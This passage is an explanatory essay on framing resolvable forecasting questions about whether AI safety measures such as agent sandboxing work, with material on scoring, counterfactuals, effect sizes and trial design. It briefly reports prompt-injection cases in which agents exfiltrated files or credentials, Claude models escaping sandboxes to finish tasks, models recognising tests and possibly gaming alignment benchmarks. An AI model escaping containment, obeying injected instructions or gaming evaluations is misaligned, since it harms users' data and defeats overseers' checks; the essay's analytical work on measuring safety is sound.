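# Writing resolvable forecasting questions about whether AI safety interventions work

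## Forecasting questions and claims about safety measures

A forecasting question is about a future outcome, and people answer it with a probability or a range of values. Once the outcome is known, the organizers score each answer for accuracy. The US intelligence community has sponsored forecasting tournaments, and public websites host questions on economics, geopolitics, health and artificial intelligence.

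People who work on AI safety make many claims that look ready to be turned into forecasting questions about whether a safety intervention works. A safety intervention is a deliberate change to a model, its training, its surroundings or the rules on its use, meant to reduce harm. One such claim is that sandboxing reduces agent misbehavior. An agent here is an AI model that carries out a task by running commands, editing files and using online services, largely without supervision. Sandboxing means running the agent in an environment that limits which files, networks and systems it can reach. Developers rely on this practice. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sandboxing among the company's "blocking interventions" for agents in training and testing and for those it uses internally.

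Whether sandboxing works sounds like something people could forecast. In those words they could not, because nobody could say afterwards who had been right.

### The parts of a question

One question on the forecasting website Metaculus had the title "Will the US unemployment rate stay above 5% through November 2021?" It resolved as No because the rate dropped below 5% before then. Below a question's title, a background section explains why the subject matters and where to start reading, but it rarely affects the answer. The resolution criteria determine the answer by stating which outcome counts as which answer, by what date and on what evidence. Definitions and unlikely cases often go into fine print below the criteria.

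Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret the criteria differently, one will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the pooled forecast will mix answers to two different questions.

The criteria usually name a resolution source, which is the publication, dataset or person from which the answer is taken. When Metaculus asked for the four-week average of new US jobless claims in July 2021, the answer was 395,000 because the source had published that figure. A question also has a closing date, after which nobody can change a forecast, and a resolution date, when the outcome should be clear. The resolution date is often a guess, so Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* require question writers to state the period a question covers in its text.

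Finally, the resolver, which may be a platform's staff, a panel or an AI system, applies the criteria and declares the answer. If the criteria don't settle the question, the resolver may annul it, which means closing it without an answer so that no forecast on it counts.

### How forecasts are scored

The best-known score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by writing down something other than what they believed. In the form now most common, the Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster's result is the average over many questions. Someone who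 always answers 50% gets 0.25. (Brier added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his own scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are twice as large.)

Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports f. The expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest when f = p. If the forecaster believes the probability is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 50% gives 0.25, and reporting 100% gives 0.30.

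Brier also suggested comparing a forecaster's score with the score from always forecasting the base rate, which is how often the outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions, so a forecaster who knew only the base rate would have answered 30% every time and scored 0.42 on Brier's scale. The actual forecasts did better, scoring 0.19, so they showed some skill.

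All of this arithmetic needs a 1 or a 0 to work on. With rain that is seldom a problem.

### The clairvoyance test

The standard check for whether an outcome will yield a clear 1 or 0 is whether someone who can see the future could say definitively that the criteria were or were not met. This check comes from decision analysis, where Ronald Howard called it the clarity test. Howard (1988) writes in *Decision Analysis* that its purpose is to make sure that "we know what we are talking about". Howard's clairvoyant can read every future newspaper and instrument but, in his later teaching, has no judgment. The clairvoyant can therefore report that a file left a server on 3 March, but not that the agent "behaved badly".

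Among the questions that struggle to pass, Metaculus lists "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" Nobody has agreed on how to tell one kind of AI goal from another. "Sandboxing reduces agent misbehavior" does no better. The clairvoyant would have to ask:

- Which sandbox? A machine with no network connection is a sandbox, and so is one that can reach a company's entire code library but not the public internet.
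- Which agents? The claim could be about one model, or about every agent that anyone runs. A sandbox that holds this year's model may not hold its successor.
- What counts as misbehavior? In one test condition in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), the language model Llama 3.1 had an attempt rate of 82% for violations but an effect rate of only 41%, because the environment blocked the rest. Someone who counts effects would credit the barrier with halving misbehavior. Someone who counts attempts would see no benefit in those same figures.
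- Compared with what? The alternative might be no sandbox at all, a looser one, or the same sandbox plus a person watching.
- By when? Without a deadline, a claim that has failed so far can always come true later.
- According to whom? The developer, an outside evaluator and a panel of experts could look at the same logs and count differently.

Answering all six makes the claim resolvable but also narrower. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015), a psychologist who helped lead the winning team in the intelligence community's tournament, describes a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Questions that resolve with absolute clarity tend to concern smaller things than policymakers care about. The answer to a question about one sandbox, one model and one list of forbidden actions provides only a little evidence about sandboxing in general.

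Forecasters may also answer a broader question than the one asked. One question in Tetlock's tournament was whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader. Some forecasters read this as "did Israel kill Arafat?" and answered no. They did badly because the investigators did find polonium, which could have got there in several ways. Someone with a strong opinion of an AI company could make the same mistake on a narrow question about a sandbox the company built.

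### Why safety claims are harder to settle than capability claims

Vague wording is a problem for all kinds of forecasts, and careful drafting fixes much of it. Claims that a safety measure works raise four further difficulties that mostly don't affect claims about what AI can do.

A single event can show that a capability claim is true. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that leading AI systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025. One set of marked answers was enough to show this. A safety measure, however, succeeds when something does not happen. A year without an escaped agent could mean that the sandbox works, that no agent tried to escape, or that one escaped and nobody noticed or reported it.

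This makes a question like "Will sandboxing prevent a serious incident in 2027?" lopsided. An incident inside a sandboxed system would point to No, but it is hard to name an observation that would establish Yes. Metaculus warns against questions that can clearly resolve in only one direction, because realistically they will either resolve that way or be annulled.

Scores also do little to separate good forecasters from bad ones when the harm is rare. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* describes a hypothetical world with a 2% chance of a catastrophe, where one occurs after about fifty years on average. If the 2% is a yearly figure, a forecaster who correctly says 2% scores 0.0004 in each year without a catastrophe, slightly worse than the 0 scored by a colleague who says 0%. If the catastrophe comes in year fifty, their totals are 0.98 and 1.00, so the correct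 forecaster finishes only slightly ahead.

Unlike a claim that a model can solve a certain problem, a claim that sandboxing reduced misbehavior also requires comparison with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the sandbox, everything else being equal. A company that sandboxes all its agents has no unsandboxed ones doing the same work in the same months. It could use data from the year before it introduced the sandbox, but the models and their tasks have changed since then.

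When a forecast shows that a risk is high, people may act on it and reduce the risk. The forecast then looks wrong, perhaps because it was useful. *Hurdles* calls this a "prevention paradox". Asking for the probability if nobody takes any measures does not solve the problem, because the question cannot resolve once somebody takes them. An experiment can show what happens without the measures, at least for the tasks in the experiment.

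The choice of measure also matters. Developers often report results on safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts or tasks. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), these scores often rise with general capability, whether or not anyone has done anything specifically to lower risk. Critics call it "safetywashing" when ordinary progress passes for safety progress. Harm can also rise while the scores barely change. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the alignment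 benchmarks that companies report.

A low rate of misbehavior on a test is a proxy for the outcome people care about, which is how agents behave in real work. Capability benchmarks are more direct, because a high score on hard mathematics problems is at least a sample of mathematical ability. They have faults too, and Bengio and colleagues note that models can get multiple-choice questions right through shortcuts, which inflates their scores. The gap between behavior on tests and in real work matters more if a model can recognize a test, and Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common.

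Finally, the developer often holds the evidence. Outsiders can run many capability tests on any model that is open to the public, but they cannot inspect the logs of agents working inside a company to check whether a sandbox held. Developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues point out that much of this stays undisclosed, some of it for legitimate commercial reasons. Companies also do not generally make standardized claims about safety "that can be cleanly verified or falsified", as Cotra writes.

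Outside reviews narrow the gap, but their terms vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. For a second review, METR, the evaluation group where all three reviewers work, also received extensive non-public data.

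METR had more access but was still not fully certain. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A forecasting platform's resolver has no such access and far less time. Metaculus rejects questions that would take its staff more than about fifteen minutes to settle, unless it judges them important enough.

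## Turning the claim into a comparison

A question about whether sandboxing reduces agent misbehavior has to spell out the counterfactual. *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a guide for people who propose research questions, includes a causal question from public health: how much does a given rise in blood lead change children's learning, in standard deviations? That wording fixes what changes, for whom, and the unit of the effect. A forecasting question about a safety measure also needs an exact alternative and a set of dates, which makes five parts:

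| Part | What the writer fixes | One way to fill it in for sandboxing |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | The measure, its version and its settings | The command sandbox in one numbered release of a coding agent, with file and network limits both on |
| Agents and tasks | The model and the work it does | One named model doing 1,000 coding tasks from a fixed list |
| Outcome | The event that counts | The agent deletes a planted file, or sends its contents to an outside server |
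| Comparison | What the agents have instead | The same release, model and tasks with the sandbox off and nothing else changed |
| Time window | When the events must happen | All runs take place between 1 March and 31 May 2027 |

Another writer could fill in every row differently and still be asking whether sandboxing works.

### What developers mean by a sandbox

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The sandbox lets the agent's commands change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved servers. Anthropic argues that neither limit works without the other, because an agent with free network access could send out a user's login keys, and an agent with free access to files could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

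Running the agent on a separate machine isolates it more strongly. Anthropic now lists six ways to isolate Claude Code. The lightest restricts only shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), so it doesn't cover the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files. The other five enclose the whole agent, for example in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

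Coding agents also differ in their defaults. Claude Code's command sandbox is off by default, but Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sandboxes commands automatically in its default mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. OpenAI also turns off Codex's network access by default. By default, the code editor Zed stops its agent from making network requests or writing outside the project.

Commands can run outside a sandbox even when the user has turned it on. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, the agent runs commands without it by default. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may also retry it outside, often after asking the user. A question about "sandboxed sessions" would therefore include some commands that no sandbox restricted.

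These details change between releases. Claude Code users can switch off the file limits while keeping the network limits, but only from version 2.1.216 onwards. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system of access rules for Codex that can't be combined with the older sandbox settings, so an old line in a settings file can decide which system applies. The question should state the version number and settings, and its time window should be short enough that neither changes.

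The question should also specify the agent's tasks, because a task list full of planted attacks will produce far more bad outcomes than a week of ordinary programming. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates harm that a user asks for, harm that the model does unasked, and harm that an outside attacker causes, for example by hiding instructions in a file the agent will read. "Agent misbehavior" suggests harm that the model does unasked, but much of the case for sandboxing concerns attackers.

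### Fewer prompts is a different outcome

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. A permission prompt is a request for the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. This is the best-known figure for sandboxing in Claude Code, but it doesn't measure either kind of harm. Anthropic wanted fewer prompts because users approved about 93% of them and paid less attention to each one as they saw more.

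The 84% figure is a good measure of interruptions but provides almost no evidence about misbehavior. A user can remove nearly all prompts by starting Claude Code without a sandbox and with an option that skips them, which would make the agent more dangerous. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* claims only that the sandbox in Cursor, another coding tool, "maintains the existing level of security" while interrupting people less.

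Fewer prompts could still increase or reduce misbehavior. Suppose Anthropic's two percentages applied to the same people. Users would refuse about 70 of every 1,000 prompts, and an 84% cut would leave 160 prompts. People might read those 160 more carefully and catch more bad actions. But some of the 70 actions users would have refused may now go ahead without a prompt, and whether they cause harm depends on how well the limits hold.

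Counting sandbox escapes comes closer to measuring harm but can still miss it. An outsider showed Anthropic how to steal files from Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, which ran code in a virtual machine. The attacker hid instructions and an access key in a file in the user's folder. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network limits allowed this because the agent has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. Anthropic said, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." This incident would count toward a question about leaked files but not one about escapes.

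### Choosing the comparison

Claude Code's sandbox has two modes with the same file and network limits. In the first, sandboxed commands mostly run without asking the user, while in the second, the agent keeps asking as before. If a question compares an unsandboxed agent that asks permission with a sandboxed agent that doesn't, the result mixes the effect of adding limits with the effect of removing a human check. That is the right comparison for a company deciding whether to switch to the first mode, but a test of the claim about sandboxing itself should keep permission prompts the same on both sides.

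*Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* proposes a similar pairing to test whether a model helps experts create new biological or chemical threats. The test is met if an expert with the model succeeds and a matched expert without it fails when given the same amount of time.

Developers often publish only one half of such a pair. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending login credentials to an outside server. In 25 tries with those instructions, the agent sent the credentials 24 times. Anthropic concludes that only file and network limits would have stopped it. That is plausible, since a blocked connection stays blocked whatever instructions the agent receives, but Anthropic gives no count for tries with those limits in place.

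### Measuring the size of the effect

Suppose agents misbehave in 4% of tasks without the sandbox and in 1% with it. There are three common ways to state the difference:

- The absolute reduction is the rate without the measure minus the rate with it: 4% − 1% = 3 percentage points.
- The relative reduction is the absolute reduction divided by the rate without the measure: 3 / 4 = 75%.
- The risk ratio is the rate with the measure divided by the rate without it: 1 / 4 = 0.25. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and anything above 1 means the measure made things worse.

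The relative reduction is 1 minus the risk ratio, so either can be calculated from the other. The absolute reduction can't be calculated from them alone. If the rate fell from 0.04% to 0.01%, the relative reduction would still be 75% and the risk ratio 0.25, but the absolute reduction would be only 0.03 percentage points. The sandbox would prevent about one bad task in every 3,300, instead of about one in every 33.

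Whether a question asks about relative or absolute change can decide how it resolves. If sandboxing lowers the misbehavior rate from 4% to 1%, "Will sandboxing cut misbehavior by at least half?" resolves Yes, while "Will sandboxing cut misbehavior by at least five percentage points?" resolves No. "Will it cut misbehavior by 5%?" is worse than either because readers could interpret it as a relative or an absolute change. A question that uses a ratio also needs a rule for the case where agents without the sandbox never misbehave, because the ratio is then undefined.

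### Per task, per session or per user

A misbehavior rate also needs a denominator, such as tasks, sessions or users. In a hypothetical company, 100 people each run ten sessions of ten tasks, first without a sandbox and then with one. A session or a user counts as affected if at least one task goes wrong.

| Counted per | Without sandbox | With sandbox | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 400 of 10,000 (4%) | 100 of 10,000 (1%) | 75% |
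| Session | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 50% |
| User | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0% |

All three rows describe the same events. Without the sandbox, each affected session had two bad tasks. With it, each had one, but the same number of users still had at least one bad task. A forecaster who expects a 75% reduction would be right about the number of bad tasks but badly wrong about the number of affected users.

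Attack success rates depend heavily on whether the unit is a single attempt or a series of attempts. On a benchmark of attacks that use hidden instructions, Anthropic reports that attackers succeed against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and about 5–6% of the time when they can make 100 attempts and adapt as they go. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the rate for 100 attempts would be about 9.5%, so testers have to measure the longer series directly.

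The number of tasks may also change, so someone worried about total harm should ask about the total number of bad tasks. Anthropic notes that a tight boundary lets people relax their oversight, and agents that stop less often can do more work. If the invented company's agents did 50,000 tasks with the sandbox instead of 10,000, a rate of 1% would mean 500 bad tasks, up from 400. The total would have risen by a quarter even though the rate per task fell by 75%.

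### Four questions inside "does it work?"

People who ask whether sandboxing works may want to know whether it works in tests, whether it works in use, whether people will adopt it, or whether it will keep working as models improve. The answers can differ, and each question needs different evidence.

Comparisons made in tests are the easiest to settle, because testers can change the sandbox and hold everything else fixed. One example is the experiment in which the environment blocked about half of Llama 3.1's attempted violations. It covers only the tasks and attacks that the testers thought of.

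In real use, a safeguard is part of a larger system. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code in a project folder run before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted the folder. In the most direct case, the code was a type that runs outside the command sandbox, so testing only the sandbox would have missed the flaw.

Adoption can be described without a counterfactual. For example, OpenAI requires its staff to run Codex in a sandboxed mode. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Ozisik et al., 2026) covers adoption more widely, documenting the safety features of 30 agents from public information and emails with developers. A later edition could show how many agents have a sandbox by default, but not how many users leave it on. Even the defaults might be hard to establish, because the Index team found that developers share far more about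 product features than about safety, and companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries.

Adoption limits an intervention's total effect. If a sandbox prevents 75% of harmful actions among those who use it, and they would otherwise account for 20% of all harmful actions, the total falls by only 15%.

Whether a sandbox keeps working depends on what later models can do. Anthropic writes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes around restrictions, and that some Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task. A question about a named model doesn't cover later models. To cover them, the writer can ask about the developer's most capable public model on a future date, tested in the same sandbox.

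### Choosing which question to ask

These choices produce dozens of possible questions, and forecasters' time is limited. One way to choose among them is by value of information, which is how much the answer to a question would change someone's belief about a larger question, averaged over the possible answers. The larger question can be too broad or distant to resolve soon, as long as the smaller one can be resolved.

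McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, define it as follows. Let U be the larger claim and c a Yes on the smaller question. Then

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

P(U|c) is the probability of U if the smaller question resolves Yes. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. For a new probability q and an old one p, D equals q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)). Dividing the result by the value of learning U itself gives a percentage of the maximum.

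Suppose a safety manager thinks there is a 50% chance that sandboxing at least halves harmful actions by coding agents in real work. Two questions are on offer:

- Will a controlled test show at least a halving? The manager gives this 50%, and would move to 70% on a Yes and 30% on a No. It scores about 12% of the maximum.
- Will the developer withdraw its sandbox because it made no difference? The manager gives this 2%, and would drop to 1% on a Yes but rise only to 51% on a No. It scores about 2%.

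The withdrawal would be far more striking news, but it probably will not happen, so the question about the test is about six times as valuable.

McCaslin and colleagues, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, tried this on a much larger question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with an outstanding forecasting record. In about an hour, each interviewee named events that were at least 10% likely by some earlier date and would greatly change their estimate. The researchers turned these into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, which gave a rough ranking. The researchers then asked for more careful forecasts on a small selection of the questions, at about 20 minutes each.

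They compared 13 of the interview questions with ten popular AI questions from the platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). For 2050–2070 they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). The most informative interview question, about AI causing more than a million deaths followed by an ineffective response, scored 6.34% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the most informative platform question.

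Those values came from only seven or eight superforecasters per question. Eleven experts also gave forecasts, but only four to six answered each question, and the comparison with the platforms excludes their answers. With so few people, one person can dominate the average. A question about AI systems shutting people out of voting, banking or other parts of ordinary life averaged 3.55%, largely because it scored 25% for one superforecaster. Without that person, the average would be about 0.5%.

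I would trust the method more than the nine-fold figure, which probably also overstates the advantage of the interview questions. The same superforecasters' quick ratings had helped select which interview questions were compared, whereas the platform questions were chosen mainly for their popularity. Platforms also don't try to maximize this kind of value.

The study also shows that a question's score can depend heavily on who rates it. A question about whether an aligned, highly general AI would exist by 2070 scored 14.71% with the experts and 0.37% with the superforecasters. A writer choosing among sandboxing questions should therefore get the probabilities from the people who will act on the answer rather than borrow someone else's ranking. Each candidate question needs only three, P(U), P(c) and P(U|c), because P(U|not c) follows from them.

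Thresholds are worth adjusting at this stage if the answer looks too certain, as McCaslin and colleagues' question writers did. If the safety manager is already 97% sure that a sandbox will lower the misbehavior rate at least slightly, she will learn almost nothing from a Yes. She could learn more by asking whether the rate will fall by half.

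## Questions about the result of an experiment

The counterfactual is easiest to settle when somebody measures it. A randomized experiment assigns the intervention to people or runs by chance, so apart from luck, the two groups differ only in whether they got it. The group without the intervention supplies the counterfactual. A resolver then needs only two numbers from one set of results, and nobody has to argue about what the agents would otherwise have done.

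AI agents suit this design better than people do. Identical copies of an agent can do the same tasks in both groups, whereas a person who has done a task once is no longer a beginner at it.

### A trial that surprised its forecasters

In summer 2025 the nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI models help novices with the laboratory work involved in making a virus. The trial tested access to AI, a possible source of harm, rather than a safety measure. The same design could test a safety measure such as a sandbox, by giving it to one random group and not the other.

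One of the trial's researchers recalled in a post for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, which gave reason to expect a large effect.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. The participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: keeping human cells alive through several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

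Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict both rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts:

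| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The superforecasters came closest to both rates, and the virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were furthest away. But with so few people in each group, none of these differences was statistically significant.

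The ranking also depends on which quantity is forecast. The virologists' medians imply that AI access would raise success by about a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Ratios of medians give only a rough idea of what each group believed, but the virologists might well have scored better on a question about the relative effect, because they were badly wrong about how hard the tasks were for a novice and that error largely cancels out in a ratio.

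Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage, a much larger question that no trial can settle. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters had also seen each other's forecasts by then, so the trial may not account for the whole shift.

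The forecasters would have changed their estimates more if the result had been different. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% succeeded with AI models and 5% without, they gave a median outbreak risk of 0.7%. They didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

Those forecasts may prove too low. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examines the participants' conversations with the models and finds that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice. A question about "AI models" therefore needs to name them, or at least specify their release dates, just as a question about sandboxing needs a version number.

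### How two people could have reversed the answer

The question "Will a larger share of the AI group complete the core tasks?" would have resolved No. One more success in the AI group would still have left it slightly behind, at 5 of 77 against 5 of 76, but two more would have put it ahead, at 7.8% against 6.6%.

Hong and colleagues report a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, and researchers calculate it so that, over many experiments, 95% of such ranges contain the true value. These data fit a success rate anywhere from about a quarter of the comparison group's rate to more than two and a half times that rate. The No would have been correct, but with an interval this wide it would have given little information.

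The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of a statistically significant result if the assumed effect was real. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. At the success rate observed without AI, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

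Other outcomes from the same trial favored the group with AI models. People in that group got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as suggesting a positive trend. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI models and 55.3% without. The difference just missed significance when Hong and colleagues counted everyone they had randomized (p = 0.059), but it was significant when they counted only the 128 people who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025). The question "Will AI access significantly improve cell culture?" would have resolved No under the first analysis and Yes under the second, and few question writers would think to specify which one to use.

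Counting every participant or run assigned to a group is usually safer than counting only those that finish, because the measure may cause people to drop out or agents to crash. If a sandbox makes difficult tasks time out and the tester discards those runs, the remaining tasks are easier on average than those in the other group.

Researchers can also change an experiment's rules after forecasters have read them. Hong and colleagues switched to a different statistical test because so few people succeeded. They also cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original, because they could give participants only small amounts of DNA. They made both changes before learning who was in which group, and both look reasonable, but a question that copied the original virus threshold could have counted different people as successful. A question can follow the final analysis plan that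 the researchers register before they see results by group, or it can set its own rule and require the raw counts, so that the resolver doesn't have to choose between the old rules and the new ones.

### Significance, Bayes factors and size

Researchers who run forecasting markets on experiments have used two main definitions of a positive result. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if the result is positive, and the price serves as an estimate of the probability of a positive result.

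In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) asked forecasters whether 28 classic psychology findings would appear again in new experiments. A replication counted as successful if its effect went in the same direction as the original and had a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect. By this rule, 16 of the 28 findings (57%) replicated. The markets had given the findings an average chance of 70%, and a survey had given them 65%. If a market price above 50% counts as a Yes, the markets were right about 18 findings, only two more than someone who always answered Yes.

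This criterion is easy to apply when each study has one main test. Eight of the 28 studies had several, so the organizers had to state how many tests needed to succeed. A safety experiment that measures deleted files, leaked passwords and blocked connections raises the same problem.

Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, ran markets on 22 hypotheses about what motivates groups to innovate. The hypotheses came from a research program of DARPA, the US defense research agency. To meet the criterion, a hypothesis needed an effect in the predicted direction and a Bayes factor of at least 10, meaning the data were at least ten times as likely under the hypothesis as under a stated alternative. The 39 traders gave the hypotheses an average probability of 58% of meeting the criterion, but only six (27%) did. The market prices had no statistically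 significant correlation with the outcomes.

Viganola and colleagues could not tell whether the unfamiliar criterion contributed to the poor forecasts. The hypotheses were also new, so traders had no earlier result to go on. In replication projects, the original p-value is a useful guide. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite pooled data in which 74% of findings with an original p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of findings with higher p-values.

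A Bayes factor can favor "no effect" as strongly as it can favor an effect. This is a clear advantage for a safety question, because a p-value above 0.05 might mean that the sandbox does nothing or that the experiment was too small. With a Bayes factor, a writer can offer three answers: evidence for a reduction, evidence against one, and too little evidence either way. However, the factor depends on how large an effect the hypothesis predicts, so the question has to state this size in numbers, as the DARPA survey did for every hypothesis. The p-value is probably the better choice for a public question, because many readers will know p-values and few will know Bayes factors.

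A result can meet either criterion even if the effect is too small to matter. One of the six supported DARPA hypotheses had an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, and researchers usually consider even 0.2 small. Someone who can run an agent 100,000 times will find a statistically significant difference between almost any two setups. Chandrashekar and colleagues recommend reporting both a replication's significance and how its effect size compares with the original's. A question about a safety measure should likewise set a minimum effect size.

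### How many runs the experiment needs

For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation gives the number of runs needed in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true misbehavior rates without and with the measure. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, and the 0.84 to 80% power. If a sandbox cuts misbehavior from 2% to 1%, the formula gives

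7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300 runs per group.

Detecting a drop in the failure rate from 4% to 1% takes about 420 runs per group, but detecting a drop from 0.2% to 0.1% takes about 23,500. For the rarest failures, this kind of comparison becomes impractical.

The formula assumes independent runs. If a tester runs 46 tasks 50 times each, the results of those 2,300 runs may still depend heavily on a few odd tasks. Using more distinct tasks helps. Giving both groups the same tasks also helps if the analysis compares the groups task by task.

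Forecasters need to know the planned number of runs because it affects the probability they should give. Suppose someone is certain that the sandbox halves misbehavior from 2% to 1%, and the experiment will use 1,000 runs per group. The experiment's power is about 45%, so they should give 45% to "Will the reduction be statistically significant?" A reader who sees only the forecast would mistake it for doubt about the sandbox. Chandrashekar and colleagues avoided much of this problem by telling forecasters that every replication would have at least 95% power to detect an effect of the original size.

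### Thresholds on the estimate and on the interval

A question can set its threshold on the point estimate (the observed difference) or on the confidence interval around it. This choice can affect the chance of a Yes more than the threshold's value does. The table shows the approximate chance of a Yes under four criteria if the sandbox truly halves the rate of misbehavior from 2% to 1%.

| Resolves Yes if | 1,000 runs per group | 2,300 runs per group |
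|---|---|---|
| The sandboxed agents misbehave less often | 96% | Over 99% |
| The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero | 45% | 80% |
| The observed rate falls by at least half | 50% | 50% |
| The whole 95% interval shows a fall of more than half | 2% | 2% |

The true effect here is a fall of exactly half, so a question asking whether the observed fall will be at least half has about an even chance of resolving yes, however many runs the experiment includes. Setting the threshold at the result informed people expect makes the question uncertain, which is good for testing forecasters, but luck will decide much of the outcome.

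Requiring the whole interval to clear the threshold protects against lucky results. A Yes then means the data are hard to reconcile with a reduction of less than half. But a No could result from a weak sandbox, a small experiment, or a sandbox that does exactly what its maker promised.

For most purposes, it works better to require both that the observed rate falls by at least half and that the confidence interval excludes zero effect. With 20 bad runs in 1,000 without the sandbox and 10 in 1,000 with it, the rate has halved, but the 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.24 to 1.06, which includes 1 (no effect). Different methods of calculating an interval can disagree in a case this close, so the question should name one. Alternatively, the writer can avoid choosing a threshold by asking forecasters to give a range for the risk ratio.

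### From a published finding to a new question

Published experiments are a good source of questions because someone has already designed the comparison and shown that it can be run. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used five of Anthropic's Claude models to study why teams of AI agents sometimes act less safely than a single agent.

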